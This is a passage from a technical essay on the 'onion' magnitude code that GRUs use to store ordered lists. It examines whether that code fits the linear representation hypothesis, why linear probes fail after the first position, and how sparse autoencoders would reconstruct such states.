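Other studies of sequence memory describe the network's state as a linear function of a sum of tensor products, each combining a symbol's vector with the vector for its position. (The tensor product of two vectors is a table of every coordinate of one multiplied by every coordinate of the other.) McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs, transformers and other networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They then replaced each network's internal encoding of the list with a sum of this kind. When the position vectors encoded the distance from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the correct output at least 97% of the time on average for every combination of network and task. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports 99.97% for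 a similar experiment with six-symbol sequences.

These results are consistent with the onion code, which is a special case of such a sum. If all position vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length, each product reduces to the symbol's vector scaled by the length of the position vector. Momeni and colleagues make the same connection for both the onion and the spiral. The replacement experiments therefore can't distinguish a magnitude code from one with separate subspaces. Distinguishing them would require checking whether the fitted position vectors are parallel.

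Recurrent networks can also use quite different geometries. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025), networks that had to remember several stimuli in sequence arranged their states on a torus-shaped surface, which changed shape as the networks recalled the stimuli.

The closest result for transformers concerns only token position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines attention heads that write a new code for a token's position into the residual stream. The size of the vector a head writes correlated only weakly with the token's distance from the start of the text (0.31 at most). Position instead corresponded to a point on a smooth two-dimensional curve. This counts against a magnitude code in those heads, but it doesn't test how a transformer would store a whole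 list of symbols in one activation. Transformers have less need to do that because they can attend to earlier tokens.

State-space models are a more natural place to look. These recurrent networks were designed as an alternative to transformers that needs less computation, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with them in mind. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) explains that the output of Mamba-2, a well-known state-space model, is a sum over past tokens in which each token's weight includes the decay from every later step. If each step multiplied the state by 0.4, the last three tokens would have decay weights of 0.16, 0.4 and 1. These weights would form an onion with the latest token outermost, which would suit recall in reverse order.

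Trained models may not use such a code even if the formula permits it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines Mamba models trained to store key-value pairs and return the value for any given key. Projecting the compressed state back onto the vocabulary approximately recovered the table of pairs. But one wouldn't expect an onion code here, because the task requires access to any entry at any time, which an onion code can't provide.

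*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists GRUs as the only networks with a known onion representation. Apart from the LSTM study, there appear to be no published attempts to run the magnitude edits on other architectures. A fair test on a state-space model would use a task that requires recalling items in order, such as copying a list, and would vary the size of the state, since the GRUs switched to separate subspaces once their state was large enough.

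## In what sense the onion representation is nonlinear

Whether the onion code is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In the toy model of Csordás and colleagues, the state is a sum of fixed vectors, as the hypothesis requires, but linear probes can't read most of what it contains. An SAE could reconstruct such a state perfectly, in which case its reconstruction error would not show that linear probes fail.

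### Positions that share their directions

Csordás and colleagues compare the onion with a code that gives each position its own subspace. With separate subspaces, one can read or replace the symbol at any position without affecting the others. In an onion code, a symbol has the same direction at every position, so every direction contains contributions from several positions. They conclude that the layers are "impossible to locate in distinct linear subspaces".

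This is easy to check in the toy model, where the first symbol's vector is scaled by 1, the second's by 0.4 and the third's by 0.16. Suppose some subspace held only the second symbol. Changing the first symbol couldn't change its contents, so the subspace would have to be perpendicular to the difference between any two symbols' vectors. But changing the second symbol shifts the state by 0.4 times such a difference, so that wouldn't change the subspace's contents either. The same is true of the third symbol, so a subspace unaffected by the first symbol holds no information about any of them.

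The evidence from trained networks supports the same conclusion. In the LSTM that repeats English words, Momeni and colleagues also tried subspaces that each covered two neighbouring positions. Exchanging these subspaces gave the intended result for only 23% of real-word targets and 17% of nonword targets.

### The state is still a sum

Now let "a at position 2" be a feature, with the value 1 if the list has a there and 0 if it doesn't. Its vector is 0.4 times v(a), the vector of the symbol a. Thirty symbols and nine positions give 270 such features, and every state in the toy model is the sum of the vectors of the features present. The list (b, a, b), for example, has the state

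v(b) + 0.4 v(a) + 0.16 v(b).

The onion representation fits f = Az, the definition of linear representation that Garg and colleagues use. Their definition puts no condition on the columns of A, so it allows the 270 vectors here to lie along 30 lines, nine on each.

The onion paper's formulas support this objection. The paper defines one map from the state to a list of symbol vectors and another back to the state. The first map needs a trained probe that removes symbols one at a time, but the second is a weighted sum. An SAE likewise has a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder. The onion edit also does not depend on the rest of the list, so its success in the two smallest sizes is evidence that the symbols' contributions add, at least approximately, in real GRUs.

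Researchers had described GRU states with sums of this kind before the onion paper. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained GRUs with 60-dimensional states to reproduce lists of up to six digits, then replaced each state with a fitted sum of digit-and-position terms. Using these sums, the networks reproduced 87% of the lists when position meant distance from the start, and over 99% when it meant distance from both ends.

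The way a GRU updates its state may explain why both ends matter. With the gates from the earlier example (1, 0.29 and 0.10), the first symbol ends at a scale of 0.71 in a list of two and 0.64 in a list of three. But the fit doesn't show that those networks used parallel vectors. Ten digits at six positions make 60 combinations, so a 60-dimensional state had room for a separate direction for each combination.

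Using "a at position 2" as a feature is less of a trick than inventing the "French quotation" feature to turn an interaction into a sum. Each of the 270 features is a plain fact about the input that a person could write down in advance. Listing them separately does hide some structure, since the 270 vectors can all be computed from 30 symbol vectors and nine scales. McCoy and colleagues (2026) doubt that language models store word-and-role pairs as unrelated concepts, since the models would have to learn an enormous number of them. Their fitted sums also work for combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This is evidence that the vectors share structure, which is compatible with adding them.

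### Why a linear probe fails

The following proof isn't from the literature and needs only two comparisons. Suppose a linear probe scores every list with a at position 2 higher than any list without a there. Let p(a) and p(b) be the probe's dot products with v(a) and v(b), and let x and y be any other symbols.

- (b, a, y) must score higher than (a, b, y), so p(b) + 0.4 p(a) > p(a) + 0.4 p(b), which means p(b) > p(a).
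- (x, a, y) must score higher than (x, b, y), so 0.4 p(a) > 0.4 p(b), which means p(a) > p(b).

These requirements contradict each other, so no such probe exists. The argument holds for any symbol vectors, any γ between 0 and 1, and every position after the first. Adding a constant or a threshold doesn't help, because the scores are in the wrong order. In Garg and colleagues' terms, no linear probe can keep its error below 0.5 on every list, so none has a lower worst-case error than a probe that always outputs 0.5.

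The first position is different because a threshold can detect its symbol. If the symbol vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the dot product with v(a) is at least 1 when a comes first and at most 0.67 when it doesn't, so a threshold between those values works every time. Reading the feature's value accurately is harder, because later copies of a also raise the dot product. Even the best linear probe is off by about 0.33 on at least one nine-symbol list. Like "Tuesday" on the weekday circle, the first symbol meets the threshold standard but not the small-error standard.

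A linear probe that only has to be accurate on average does no better after the first position. When all symbols are equally common, the best linear probe treats them alike, so it can only rank them by how strongly they appear in the state, and the first symbol always ranks highest. A probe trained in the usual way to predict the second symbol would therefore predict the first, and be right on one list in thirty.

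McCoy and colleagues explain the failure with a general condition. An exact linear procedure can recover the symbol at each position from a sum of symbol-and-position terms if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Parallel position vectors fail this condition completely, because each is a multiple of every other.

The proof assumes a single scale per position, but each coordinate in a trained GRU can have its own scale. The probe's score for a symbol can then depend on position in more complicated ways, and the two comparisons no longer have to conflict. The evidence for real GRUs is empirical. Linear probes recovered only 1% of whole lists from states with 64 numbers.

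Even that 1% is more than a probe could score on a pure onion code. Almost all the test lists have at least four symbols, because the million training lists include nearly every shorter one. A probe that got the first symbol right and guessed the rest would recover far fewer than one such list in a thousand. If errors at different positions were independent, a probe scoring 1% would get roughly 40% of the symbols right. Trained states therefore seem to be partly readable, but not well enough to recover the whole list.

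Linear reading may work better in the LSTM. Momeni and colleagues found that a sound's direction changes with position, so its position vectors aren't parallel and the proof doesn't apply.

### Which claims fail

Alternatively, the feature for b can be its total weight in the state, which is 1.16 for the list (b, a, b). This gives 30 features instead of 270. In the toy model, nearly every claim is true under one choice of features and false under the other.

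| Claim | 30 features: total weight of each symbol | 270 features: symbol at a position |
|---|---|---|
| The state is a sum of fixed vectors times feature values | Holds | Holds |
| Each feature has its own direction | Holds | Fails, since nine features share each direction |
| A longer vector means more of the same feature | Holds, but only because of how the feature is defined | Fails |
| A linear probe can read every feature | Holds | Fails after the first position |

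The third row concerns intensity as scaling, a property from Chris Olah's note for Anthropic under which a feature's meaning can change only with the vector's angle. The onion code violates this, because multiplying the vector for "a at position 2" by 2.5 gives exactly the vector for "a at position 1". Scale in an onion code marks a symbol's position, and a symbol can't be at position 2 more or less strongly.

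Olah also considered requiring that a linear function be able to recover a feature's intensity, apart from some noise. The 270 features fail that test as well. His note came out before the onion paper, and neither he nor Lewis Smith, who separated the strong form from the weak one, appears to have published a reply to the paper.

The onion representation is a milder case than the one in Olah's warning about having to start over, which Csordás and colleagues cite. It is still additive, and a person who knows the scales can edit the state by adding vectors.

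The best defence of the strong form uses the 30 total weights. At each step, the toy model only has to find the symbol with the largest total weight. It never has to detect "a at position 2", because the second symbol is the outermost one when its turn comes. On this view, the only features are the total weights, and order comes from the procedure that reads them.

Choosing different features can be a discovery. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the stones of the player to move from the opponent's.

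For the onion, though, this defence has a drawback: a list of features that omits position leaves out what a person would want to find. The network has to remember the order of the symbols, and an edit can change the symbol at one position while leaving the others alone. If "a at position 2" counts as a feature, the onion code refutes both the claim that every feature has its own direction and the claim that all features are linearly accessible. It does not refute f = Az under either choice of features.

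Lee and colleagues think the hypothesis should always name a model, a place in that model, a feature and a dataset. They count a feature as linearly represented if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an average loss below a stated tolerance. Their definition is about whether a feature can be read from the activation, so the objection that the state is a sum doesn't apply to it. With a strict tolerance on classification errors, the first symbol in the same toy state would count as linearly represented, but the second would not.

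*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the related point that a feature count has to specify what the network must do with each feature. A network that repeats a list needs only one symbol at a time. An onion code keeps that symbol easy to read, while the probe can't read the symbols needed later. This fits Elhage and colleagues' argument that linear accessibility serves the next step of the computation.

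### What an SAE would do with an onion

Suppose we train an SAE on states from the toy model, with perpendicular symbol vectors. Thirty latents, one per symbol, can reconstruct every state exactly. A nine-symbol list contains about 7.9 different symbols on average, so roughly eight latents would be active at once. The reconstruction error is zero, so its linear and nonlinear parts are also zero.

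For the list (b, a, b), the latent for b has the value 1.16 and the latent for a has the value 0.4. A researcher who looked at the lists that activate each latent would call them "contains b" and "contains a". Both labels are correct, but they leave out the order. The values determine the order, but the researcher would have to know that the network uses an onion code, and what its scales are, to work it out.

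A wider dictionary wouldn't add the missing features. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and the proof shows that no such boundary separates the lists with a at position 2 from the others. (TopK latents compete with one another, so the proof doesn't cover them.)

An SAE with a small but nonzero error could do much worse. In nine-symbol lists, the first symbol accounts for 84% of the variance, the second for 13%, the third for 2%, and the last six together for 0.4%. Suppose a JumpReLU SAE's loss includes a penalty of 0.01 for each active latent. Dropping a latent with value v adds v² to the squared error, so dropping any value below 0.1 lowers the loss. The fourth symbol has a value of 0.064 if it doesn't appear elsewhere in the list. The SAE would lose most of the last six symbols and still explain about 99.6% of the variance.

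Running the network on the reconstruction would expose this second problem, because the output would go wrong after the third symbol. It wouldn't expose the first, because a perfect reconstruction leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

Trained GRUs may need a larger dictionary. In the formula for the onion edit, sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b, every coordinate has its own g, γ, β and b. The number of directions depends on how much these vary:

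- If the scales for different positions are all proportional to one another, each symbol needs one direction, for a total of 30.
- If all coordinates share the same γ but differ in g, β and b, each symbol's vectors can spread over three dimensions, for a total of 90.
- If γ also differs between coordinates, each symbol could have nine separate directions, for a total of 270.

A state with 64 numbers can't hold 90 or 270 perpendicular directions, so an ordinary encoder would make mistakes and leave some reconstruction error. But if the vectors for neighbouring positions are almost parallel, an SAE that picks the wrong position adds little to that error. A low error would therefore be poor evidence that the SAE had recovered the order.

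There appear to be no published SAEs trained on onion states. The closest work, *WriteSAE* (2026), develops SAEs for the state of recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues' networks would make a good test, because linear probes mostly fail on the 64-number networks with feedback and mostly succeed on those without it. One could train SAEs of the same width and L0 on both. If their errors were similar, SAE error would not reflect a large difference in how well linear probes can read the states.

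The toy case shows that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee linearly readable features. Nor does nonlinear error imply nonlinear features, since ordinary linear features can also leave nonlinear error.

### Do large models use codes like this?

Csordás and colleagues suspect that language models are under the same pressure to compress as the smallest GRUs, and a rough comparison of features to dimensions supports this. The repeat task has 270 combinations of symbol and position, or about four per dimension in a GRU with 64 dimensions. Separate subspaces for positions were rare at 256 dimensions and common at 512, where dimensions outnumber combinations. An SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B has almost 300 latents per dimension, so by this measure a language model looks more like the smallest GRUs than the largest.

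The result is similar if we count only the features that are active at the same time. Garg and colleagues' upper bound on the dimensions needed for linear reading grows with the square of the number of active features. With nine active features, the square is 81, compared with 64 dimensions in the small GRU. With sixty, it is 3,600, compared with 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B. The comparison is crude, because the researcher chooses the L0 (the number of active features) and the bound covers the worst case.

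However, crowding alone doesn't lead to an onion code, since the equally crowded networks without feedback learned a mostly linear code. The onion code also requires a task that uses the stored items strictly in order. Much of what a language model stores doesn't seem to be used that way. A layer that predicts the next word may need the language, the topic and the grammatical subject all at once, and an onion code would make only the outermost of these easy to read.

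Removing the layers is also more awkward in a transformer. A GRU updates one state, so once it subtracts a symbol, that symbol stays subtracted. A transformer can't change its activations for earlier tokens. To recite a list from an onion stored at one token, it would have to attend to that token at every step and subtract everything it had already produced. It could instead attend directly to the original list, which is usually still in the context.

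These are reasons to expect onion codes to be rare in language models, though there is little direct evidence either way. Csordás and colleagues complain that interpretability research is converging on methods that can only find linear codes. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives this some support, listing six studies that report counterexamples to the hypothesis and several times as many that assume it to justify linear tools. The onion paper is the only one of the six that doesn't study large pretrained models, and the other five report circles, spirals or clusters.

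Momeni and colleagues point out that the onion code resembles a much older idea from psychology, the primacy gradient, in which people remember a list by holding earlier items more strongly than later ones. This resemblance makes the code a plausible solution wherever a system with limited memory has to recall things in order. In language models, the best places to look for it are probably tasks such as copying a long string or carrying out a numbered plan, especially in recurrent models that can't look back at earlier tokens.

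A first check would need only existing public SAEs. In the toy model, a symbol that occurs once gives its latent a value of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on, depending on its position. One could search the public SAEs for latents whose values cluster at a few separate levels, then test whether the texts at each level differ in *kind*, for example in where an item comes in a list. Labelling a latent from its strongest examples, as is usual, would miss this because those examples all come from the outermost layer.
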